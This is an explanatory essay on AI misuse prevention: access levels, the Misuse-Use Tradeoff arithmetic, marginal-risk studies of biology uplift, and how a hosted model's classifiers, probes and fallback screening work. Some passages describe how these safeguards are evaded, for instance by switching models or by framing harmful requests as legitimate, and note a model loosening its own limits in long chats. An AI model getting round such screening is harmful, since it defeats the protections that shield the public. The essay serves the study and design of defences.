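# Preventing malicious use of AI and computing while keeping access open

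## Open access, dual use and the ways to aim a restriction

A request to an AI model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a software developer who wants to repair a program, or from a criminal who has obtained someone else's program and wants to break into the computers that run it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this request to explain that restrictions meant to stop attackers have often hindered defenders because such wording doesn't reveal the user's purpose.

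Computers, online services and AI models are useful largely because almost anyone can use them, but a small number of people use them to do damage. Companies and governments try to stop those people by screening requests, closing accounts, checking identities, altering the tools, protecting the targets of attacks and prosecuting offenders. Every one of these measures misses some malicious users and blocks some people who meant no harm.

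In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that the concept is political, since people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, they count the Chinese government's use of AI in persecuting Uyghurs as misuse, but that government would be unlikely to accept the label.

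A capability is dual-use when it serves both harmful and legitimate ends. Finding flaws in code and discovering drugs are both examples. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell recount how researchers used a drug discovery model to identify over 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Open access means that anyone can use a tool without asking permission or proving who they are, and it comes in degrees.

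### Degrees of access

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) sorts AI models into seven levels of access, from a model that never leaves its developer to one that anyone can copy in full. The most important factors for misuse are how much of the model's use the provider can see and how much access it can withdraw. Five levels are enough to capture those differences.

| Degree of access | What the provider can see | What the provider can undo |
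|---|---|---|
| Download | How many copies go out, and to whom if users must register | Nothing, once a copy is out |
| Hosted use without identification | Requests and answers, plus technical traces such as a network address | The whole service, or one kind of request; a blocked user can easily return |
| Hosted use with an account | One account's requests over time | That account, though its owner may open another |
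| Vetted use of a hosted model | The same, tied to a known person or organisation | That person's access, with a fair chance that they stay out |
| No release | Use by the developer's own staff | Staff access; a theft or leak is beyond recall |

A provider gives up far more control by releasing a model for download than by offering any more restricted form of access. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). The provider can log what they do, limit how many requests they send, and withdraw the service if a new danger turns up. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run on their own machine. The provider can't see how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, deleting a few lines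 of code switched off the safety filter. Even with a hosted model, though, closing a user's account does not recall the answers already given.

In practice, a model can end up more open than its developer intended. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case. This looked like vetted use, but the researchers received copies, and the model was circulating online a week after Meta began taking requests. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had meant to host that model for a while before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman (2023) in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Vetting controls who gets a downloadable model from the developer, but it does little to stop those recipients from sharing it.

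Keeping a model in-house does not fully prevent misuse either, because developers often publish papers about models they do not release. Brammer places the people who gain most from such papers in a "Goldilocks zone", meaning they are skilled enough to apply the method but not to have found it alone.

### Capability, request, user, act

A restriction can target the capability, the request, the user, or the harmful act that follows. Image generators have been subject to all four kinds, partly because people use them to make pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.

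OpenAI restricted the model's capabilities when it filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. A model that is bad at drawing such images needs less policing, but the limitation affects everyone, including painters with a legitimate interest in the nude.

A restriction can target individual requests, as when OpenAI made DALL-E 2 refuse certain prompts. Providers often do this with a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. When Anderljung and Hazell entered the prompt "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat", they got a notice that it might violate the content policy. This was a false positive, a legitimate request wrongly flagged as malicious, and they called the filters of the time fairly imprecise.

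Restrictions aimed at the user respond to a pattern of behaviour or to an identity. One refused prompt may be a misunderstanding, but fifty from the same account probably are not, and the provider can close that account without affecting other users. Other measures target what people do with the output and don't restrict the image generator. Social media platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and remove the matches, and several jurisdictions have introduced laws on making or sharing sexual deepfakes.

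A provider can restrict what a model is able to do, what requests it accepts, who can use it, or harmful acts themselves, and each choice affects a request to find software vulnerabilities differently. A model that cannot find flaws is no use to defenders. A filter on wording blocks both attackers and defenders or neither, because they can send the same request. The user's identity gives the provider some evidence of intent, since a security firm with a track record is less likely to be an attacker than an account opened this morning. Only the break-in itself fully distinguishes attackers from defenders, and by then the damage has begun, so a provider that waits for clearer evidence of intent may act too late. Anderljung and Hazell order their measures in much the same way, along what they call the Misuse Chain, and expect the later ones to be better targeted, meaning that they reduce harmful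 use much more than legitimate use.

In February 2026, OpenAI combined three kinds of restriction. It trained its coding model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials, ran automated monitors for suspicious activity, and began a trial of trusted access, a scheme that gives vetted users capabilities the general public does not get.

Restricting users by identity requires knowing who they are. The usual method is Know Your Customer (KYC), a set of checks taken from banking that establish a customer's identity before or during service. An AI developer could compare its users with lists of known scammers, or with the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, probably do something like this already to comply with the Entity List, and Anderljung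 and Hazell suggest extending the checks to other customers who are likely to misuse computing power. KYC reveals little about a customer's intent, so a first-time offender with genuine papers passes, and someone using another person's papers may pass too. Customers, nearly all of them honest, also give up some anonymity when they are checked.

### From open computing to structured access

The argument is older than AI models. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, used the word generativity for the quality that made personal computers and the internet so productive. Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, defines it as a system's capacity for "unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions" from all sorts of people. A PC ran whatever its owner installed, and the internet carried data regardless of its purpose. He also described how such systems tend to go wrong: someone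 releases a half-finished idea, contributors improve it, crowds follow, some newcomers exploit the openness, and pressure builds to close the system. Zittrain feared the closing at least as much as the abuse. Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, had already warned that consumers worried about security would prefer stability, and that regulators and markets would respond by closing down open computing. But he also criticized people who dismissed spam and viruses, because the harm fell on users who could not defend themselves.

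In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) compares computers to wheels. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but nobody proposes redesigning the wheel, because no one can make one that works for everybody except robbers. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars because a car without one is still a car, but in Doctorow's view no one knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. Manufacturers can instead build a complete computer and add software that monitors the owner and overrides her commands. Sony did roughly this when it shipped some 6 million music CDs that secretly installed a program to stop people reading the sound files.

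His argument applies better to machines that people own than to hosted AI, where the provider can refuse a request on its own hardware without installing anything on the user's. His related claim, that attempts to control networks end in surveillance, applies fairly well to hosted AI, because a provider that screens requests has to process what its users write.

AI developers faced the question publicly in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the size instead. It did not adopt what it called staged release, in which larger versions follow smaller ones, until May. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and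 the full model in November. During those nine months, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), four outside institutions studied the model, and OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry it out. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model.

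It is hard to say what the delay achieved. It may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth abusing. Abuse may also have gone unnoticed, since Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups are difficult to observe. The delay also didn't fully restrict access to the technology, because students at Brown University published a similar model before it ended, partly to show that they could.

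Staged release ends with everyone able to get a copy of the model. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which the developer instead lets people use the model without giving them a copy, under restrictions that they should not be able to get round by modifying it. (Brammer uses the term "structured access" for a gradual widening of access, such as the staged release of GPT-2.) Shevlane's idea was modelled on OpenAI's API for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI banned uses such as targeted political advertising and could cut off customers who broke the rules, while outside researchers used the same API to study the model's truthfulness and biases.

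In a summary of the paper, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane presents this as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become clear. A developer that hosts its model can still narrow or withdraw access when the effects appear. He also sees a weakness in OpenAI alone deciding what to permit, and suggests giving such decisions to a neutral third party, perhaps followed by government regulation.

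### The case for openness and the case for restriction

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to the withholding of GPT-2 in the month it happened. It was concerned that research would suffer, since a wave of new work had followed Google's full release of its language model BERT less than half a year earlier. EFF also complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but had published only a list of risks, which independent researchers could not test. It feared that if the few organisations with the huge computing power needed for this research stopped publishing, the field would come to resemble an arms race between corporate giants. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted in 2023 that consumers and governments would refuse AI controlled by a handful of American companies. Meta was giving its models away at the time and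 stood to gain if that view prevailed.

Doctorow argues on grounds of self-defence and privacy that people should be able to inspect their own devices and stop any process that works against them. He cites a school district near Philadelphia that gave its pupils laptops with hidden remote-control software and used it to photograph them thousands of times, sometimes while they were asleep or undressed at home. Hosted AI raises the same concern because users send questions about an illness, or a client's unpublished code, to someone else's computer, whereas a downloaded model can keep this information on their own. A defender who relies on a hosted model can also lose access in the middle of an attack if a classifier misclassifies her work as the attacker's.

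Most people who favour restriction accept that it has drawbacks. Anderljung and Hazell write that limits on capabilities almost always hinder some beneficial uses, and they prefer measures that act later wherever those are enough. But they support limiting capabilities in exceptional cases, because some harms are severe enough to justify even a blunt restriction, later measures may do too little on their own, and nobody can undo an open release once severe harm starts to emerge. Brammer, working with a group of experts, rates the risk of malicious use as low for unreleased models, low to medium for ordinary hosted models, medium to high for downloadable models and high for fully open models. The ordering is plausible, but the ratings are based on interviews, a survey and expert judgement rather than a count of actual incidents, and they leave out the benefits by design.

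Much of the dispute is about what a delay can achieve. OpenAI hoped that holding back the full GPT-2 model for nine months would give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow warier of what it reads. EFF answered that no vendor can patch fake text, that society has to adapt instead, and that it adapts badly to something it cannot examine. The GPT-2 case partly supports both sides. During the delay, OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI judged too low to rely on alone.

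Whether to restrict a tool probably depends on the harm it could cause. Public familiarity does not protect anyone from a nerve agent, so the case for withholding a design tool is stronger there, although an attacker still needs ingredients and governments already control the sale of many of them. Vendors can patch software flaws, so defenders can use a head start to fix them. OpenAI based its 2026 trial on that reasoning, and expected other providers' models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

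## Working out whether a restriction prevents more harm than it costs

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it removes. Anderljung and Hazell turn this into a rough calculation that compares how bad misuse is with how valuable ordinary use is, and considers how well the restriction blocks misuse without blocking ordinary use. The inputs are hard to estimate, especially how much harm an attacker would do anyway with some other tool.

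### The Misuse Chain

The calculation applies to a measure at any of the three stages of the Misuse Chain. First someone acquires the capabilities needed to misuse AI, then the misuse causes harm by some route, and then other people respond.

Some of the capabilities at the start of the chain don't come from AI. A toxin designer needs ingredients, and a propagandist with a text generator needs social media accounts that look authentic. A platform can make these accounts harder to get by asking for identification or charging a small fee for each one.

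At the harm stage, the misuse has already happened, but the damage depends on how widely the content spreads. A platform can label AI-generated posts, or slow their spread by making people open an article before they share it.

Responses to misuse include punishing offenders, compensating victims and changing the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to Idaho's consultation on its Medicaid health programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them what had written them. The US government's comment portal later added CAPTCHAs, partly because of this. The law can also pressure companies that make misuse easy. American cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

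Some early measures help later ones work without blocking anything themselves. For example, a provider can train or adjust a model to slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that a detector can pick up but readers don't notice. This watermark helps a platform label the text or the police trace it, though an offender may be able to remove it by having another model paraphrase the text.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

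Anderljung and Hazell call the conflict between stopping harmful uses and preserving good ones the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

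"Uses" here means legitimate uses. The true positive rate is the share of misuses that the measure catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it catches. The effect on misuses is how much the measure reduces the harm of a misuse it catches, and the effect on uses is how much value a legitimate use loses when it is caught. That loss ranges from very little, if the user has to answer one extra question, to almost everything, if their account is closed. Harm and value both include effects on third parties. For example, if academics lose access to a model, society also loses their scrutiny of it.

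Multiplying the terms gives a fraction with the total harm prevented on top and the total value lost on the bottom, so a measure does more good than harm when the product is above 1. The formula doesn't count the money spent on building and running the measure, or the privacy that users give up.

The paper defines the Targetedness Ratio inconsistently. Its prose divides the percentage loss in use value by the percentage reduction in harm, which would give a well-aimed measure a low score. Its formula does the reverse, with misuse in the numerator. The formula is the version to follow, because it matches the paper's later advice to look for measures with a high ratio.

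### A worked example

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 99 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones, so under 1 per cent of the people it flags are malicious.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all users who are malicious, which here is one in 10,000. Innocent users are so numerous that 1 per cent of them is about a hundred times as many people as 99 per cent of the offenders. Axelsson (1999) made this point about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false alarm rate limits their performance. University of British Columbia lecture slides on his work (UBC, 2012) describe a site with 1,000,000 audit records a day, one or two intrusions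 that leave ten records each, and a single security officer. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the officer would get about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 20 real ones. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 50,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

If only a small share of flagged people are guilty, that is a good reason not to treat a flag as proof. Blocking them can still do more good than harm, because the result also depends on how harmful the misuse would be. Suppose that one misuse does 2,000 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good, and that a block stops a flagged person completely. The Value Ratio is then 100 ÷ 999,900 × 2,000, or about 0.2, and the Targetedness Ratio is 99 ÷ 1. Their product is about 19.8, which is above 1, so blocking does more good than harm. At a false positive rate of 30 per cent, the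 product falls to about 0.66, and blocking does more harm than good.

| Measure | Offenders blocked | Innocent users blocked | Guilty share of those blocked | Product | Harm prevented minus value lost (one ordinary use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 0.2 | −800,000 |
| Detector with 30% false positives | 99 | 299,970 | 0.03% | 0.66 | −102,000 |
| Detector with 1% false positives | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 19.8 | +188,000 |
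| The 1% detector plus a second review | 89 | 100 | 47% | 1,780 | +178,000 |

A total ban blocks every offender and every innocent user, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and its product equals the Value Ratio. A ban is therefore worthwhile only if the tool does more harm than good. Real detectors can fall well short of 99 to 1. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text with a true positive rate of 26 per cent and a false positive rate of 9 per cent. A misuse detector with those rates would give a product of about 0.58 in this example.

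The last row adds a second review, in which a person checks the history of each flagged account. The reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the offenders and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent users, which raises the guilty share to about 47 per cent. But this works only if the detector and the reviewer err independently, and often they won't. Someone hired by clients to break into their systems, for example, may look suspicious to both for the same reason. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the innocent users, the guilty share would be only about 4 per cent.

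The review makes the product about 90 times larger but slightly reduces the net gain in the last column. The reviewer releases about ten offenders, who do 2,000 units of harm each, and this outweighs the good restored to 9,900 innocent people. With these numbers, the review increases the net gain only if a misuse does less than about 1,000 times as much harm as a use does good. So the formula can show whether a measure does more good than harm, but it is a poor guide to which of two worthwhile measures is better. It also counts a wrongful block only as a lost use, and many people would say that being treated as a criminal is worse than that.

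A provider can act on only some flags. Acting on all of a detector's signals is costly, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies", which are rules for how to respond to those signals.

### Marginal risk

The example assumed that a blocked offender does no harm, but he may turn to a search engine, a textbook or another model instead. Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what attackers could do without it, and restricting the tool can prevent only that harm.

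*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk a tool adds. The paper is about open-weight models, but the steps suit any tool. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. She then describes the risk without the tool and the existing defences against it, before looking for evidence that the tool adds to that risk. She also considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states her assumptions and uncertainties.

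They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still be right, but they could not show on their own that open-weight models had made society less safe. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a typical gap. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but nobody had tested whether the chatbot was more useful than Google.

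Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two cases. They found that open-weight image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because anyone could adapt a model to a particular person and then pass it on to people with no skill. This was true even though people had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low. That judgment, made in February 2024, depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Models have since become far better at hacking, so it is out of date. The researchers also said that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

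Anderljung and Hazell's formula can account for marginal risk through its term for the average effect on misuses. If a tool multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *r*, and he carries on without it after a block, the block prevents a share of the harm equal to 1 − 1/*r*. That share is one half if the tool doubles his chances and zero if it makes no difference. In the worked example, the product stays above 1 as long as the tool raises the attacker's chances by more than about 5 per cent. But honest users have alternatives too, so they usually lose less than the full value of their use when a tool is blocked, which pushes the product back up.

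The result also depends on what the analyst compares the tool with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Comparing with existing models suits a single company's decision, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, total risk can keep rising while each release looks harmless, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. Ten releases that each add 5 per cent to the risk together raise it by 63 per cent.

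According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies say they may lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. That could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. A government that can regulate all the companies at once has more reason to measure risk against a baseline without AI.

### Measuring it in a laboratory

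Researchers can measure marginal risk by giving one group the tool and another group only the alternatives, then comparing what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It tested whether language models help beginners with the practical work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

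The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

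The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

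An *r* of 1.4 would mean that a perfect block prevents about 30 per cent of the harm, which would cut the product in the worked example from 19.8 to about 6. At the top of the interval, the block would prevent about 62 per cent of the harm. At the bottom, AI hinders the attacker, so blocking it would help them. The interval is very wide, even though this is the largest trial of its kind. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not help enormously, but only weak evidence that it did not help at all.

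The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways, because they did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might spend longer on the work or learn to use the models better. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

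The most important limit is that the trial tested the models of mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations to find where they went wrong. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was perhaps 41 per cent, not 21. Clumsy lab work was therefore less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested. Much of the failure came from choices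 that a computer could have got right, and the models often gave bad advice on them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

Models of the same generation already made a large difference to work done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Solving problems at a computer doesn't show that someone could make a virus, so this result can't replace the laboratory trial, but it suggests that AI could already do a large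 part of the work for a beginner in 2025.

### What can overturn the answer

The product of 19.8 in the worked example leaves a roughly twentyfold margin before blocking stops being worthwhile. Several things can use up that margin, even though it looks comfortable.

A restriction prevents less harm if offenders can get around it. The researchers who generated 40,000 potential toxins built their model from public data and software and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, so a filter on somebody else's hosted model would not have stopped them. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, who could switch between several models, reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. If 19 out of 20 blocked offenders do the same harm with another tool, the product falls to 0.99. A detector's true positive rate can also drop once offenders learn how it works.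 Anderljung and Hazell compare this to speed cameras, which are much less effective when drivers know where they are, and suggest keeping some details of detection secret. But outsiders then can't check how many innocent people the detector catches.

Multiplying the average harm per offender by the share of offenders caught overestimates the harm a restriction prevents if those who escape are more dangerous than those who are caught. They often will be, because the skill needed to evade a detector is also useful for doing damage.

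This matters most when a rare catastrophe accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose the 100 malicious users are mostly petty and do 20 units of harm each. The product is then about 0.2, and blocking does more harm than it prevents. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that one of them does 200 million units of harm, the average harm per malicious user rises to about 2,000 and the product to about 20. If that chance is one in 100,000, the product is only about 0.4. The decision depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can observe and on whether the detector would catch that one person.

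Expert judgement doesn't narrow such probabilities much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the laboratory trial came out, including biosecurity and virology experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range. Most respondents expected AI to help more than it did. The median forecasts were 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. After respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only to 0.2 per cent.

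The survey also gives some idea of how skill translates into harm. When respondents were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. That is roughly double, so if they are right, an analyst who put a fivefold improvement straight into the formula would overstate the benefit of a block.

False positives are also spread unevenly. The 1 per cent of innocent users whom a detector flags will include many whose work looks like misuse, such as security professionals testing a network or toxicologists developing antidotes. Their work is often worth much more than the average use, partly because it protects other people. If the blocked uses were worth twenty times the average, the product would again be 0.99. The same people may also be blocked every time, which a sum over all users doesn't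 show. Anderljung and Hazell suggest an approval process for researchers with a legitimate need for outputs that a filter would otherwise block.

Several smaller problems together can have the same result. If half of the offenders switch tools, the blocked uses are worth four times the average, and the harm estimate is three times too high, the product drops from 19.8 to about 0.8.

Most of the inputs are guesses. Anderljung and Hazell end by calling for empirical estimates of the tradeoff, even for filters that were already in use. The base rate of malicious users is hard to measure because providers mainly learn about the offenders they catch. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, as in the example, more than a third of random checks of 10,000 accounts would find none. Goldstein and Sastry add that people hide misuse deliberately and that experts often expect the wrong kind of misuse. In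 the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes first estimating each step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimating what the models add. This works better for common crimes such as fraud than for disasters that have never happened. Where the inputs remain unknown, analysts can still calculate the break-even point. With the 1 per cent detector, blocking does more good than harm if a misuse does more than about 101 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. People who cannot agree on an exact figure may still agree that a stolen password falls below that threshold or that a nerve agent is far above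 it.

### When to restrict capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell use three conditions to pick out the exceptional cases that call for restricting capabilities, and these require judgement more than measurement.

Restricting access is justified only if later measures, such as defence, deterrence and punishment, would not prevent enough of the harm. Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because defending a city against one is very difficult and threatening retaliation carries a risk of escalation. For ordinary crime, societies mostly rely on catching and punishing people afterwards.

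The harm must be large, either relative to the benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs, did far more harm than good. Its Value Ratio was above 1, so even a total ban would do more good than harm. Drug discovery models may well do more good than harm overall, but the possible harm is so severe that it justifies spending heavily on a restriction precise enough to preserve most of the benefits.

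The restriction must also have little effect on legitimate use. Watermarks and records of who generated what can meet this condition because they don't reduce what the model can do. Rules that respond to a user's behaviour over many requests, instead of a single one, can also meet it.

The paper's abstract presents these as conditions to be met together, while its main text treats them as factors that make a restriction more likely to be justified. The looser reading is more practical, because a grave enough harm can justify a restriction that heavily burdens honest users. The case for restricting toxin design is strong on all three counts. The case is much weaker for spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a personalised message that seems to come from someone the victim trusts. A model can hardly distinguish such a message from a marketing email, a determined offender can retrain a model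 to write it anyway, and mail systems can screen messages on arrival whether or not a machine wrote them.

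## Screening every request

A provider that hosts a model can check each request before the user gets an answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, is a useful case because the company has explained its screening in some detail and outsiders have tested and complained about it. Fable 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had made generally available before. Anthropic would not release it without new safeguards because the company was worried about its skill at hacking and biology. A small group of vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed.

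### From request to answer

When a developer asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in some code, the first safeguard is the model's training to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports how well this training works with the other safeguards switched off. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of harmful prompts, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its Claude website, the figure was 99.53 per cent. The model refused none of the sensitive but legitimate prompts without those instructions, and 0.34 per cent with them.

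Trained refusal wrongly blocks very few people, but it lets some harmful requests through. Anthropic's reviewers also found that in long conversations the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was somewhat more easily swayed than its predecessor by harmful requests framed as legitimate.

Classifiers add a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they look for both harmful requests and harmful answers. Checking answers matters because an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous reply. In Fable 5.1, the screening for hacking has two stages. First, a probe, a detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model then examines the traffic, and the system uses both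 verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. As with the second review in the worked example, this helps most if the two stages make different mistakes.

Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, including attacks that its automated testing systems generate. It gives extra weight to long tasks in which the model works largely on its own, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

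If the classifiers find nothing wrong, the developer gets Fable 5's answer. If they flag a request made in one of Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies her. Anthropic calls this a fallback. If they flag a request made through the API, she gets a refusal unless she has chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry flagged requests.

Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 hurts an honest user less than a refusal would, because she loses only the difference in quality between the two models. An attacker also gets an answer from Opus 4.8, but he could have asked that model directly, and he still doesn't get whatever Fable 5 would have added.

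Anthropic also reviews conversations after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company has used since June. Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Fable 5's ratings picked out 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show what share of real attackers the method catches. But the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

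### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
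| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques too. Anthropic puts a technique in the top category if it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders, or if the possible harm is very high.

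Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other models could also find, since defenders can then fix them, but it did not want attackers to learn of vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could discover. This extends the idea of marginal risk to individual requests. The rule is hard to apply because the developer in the example usually can't know how well hidden the flaws in her code are until something has found them, and a classifier may not be able to determine this from her request either.

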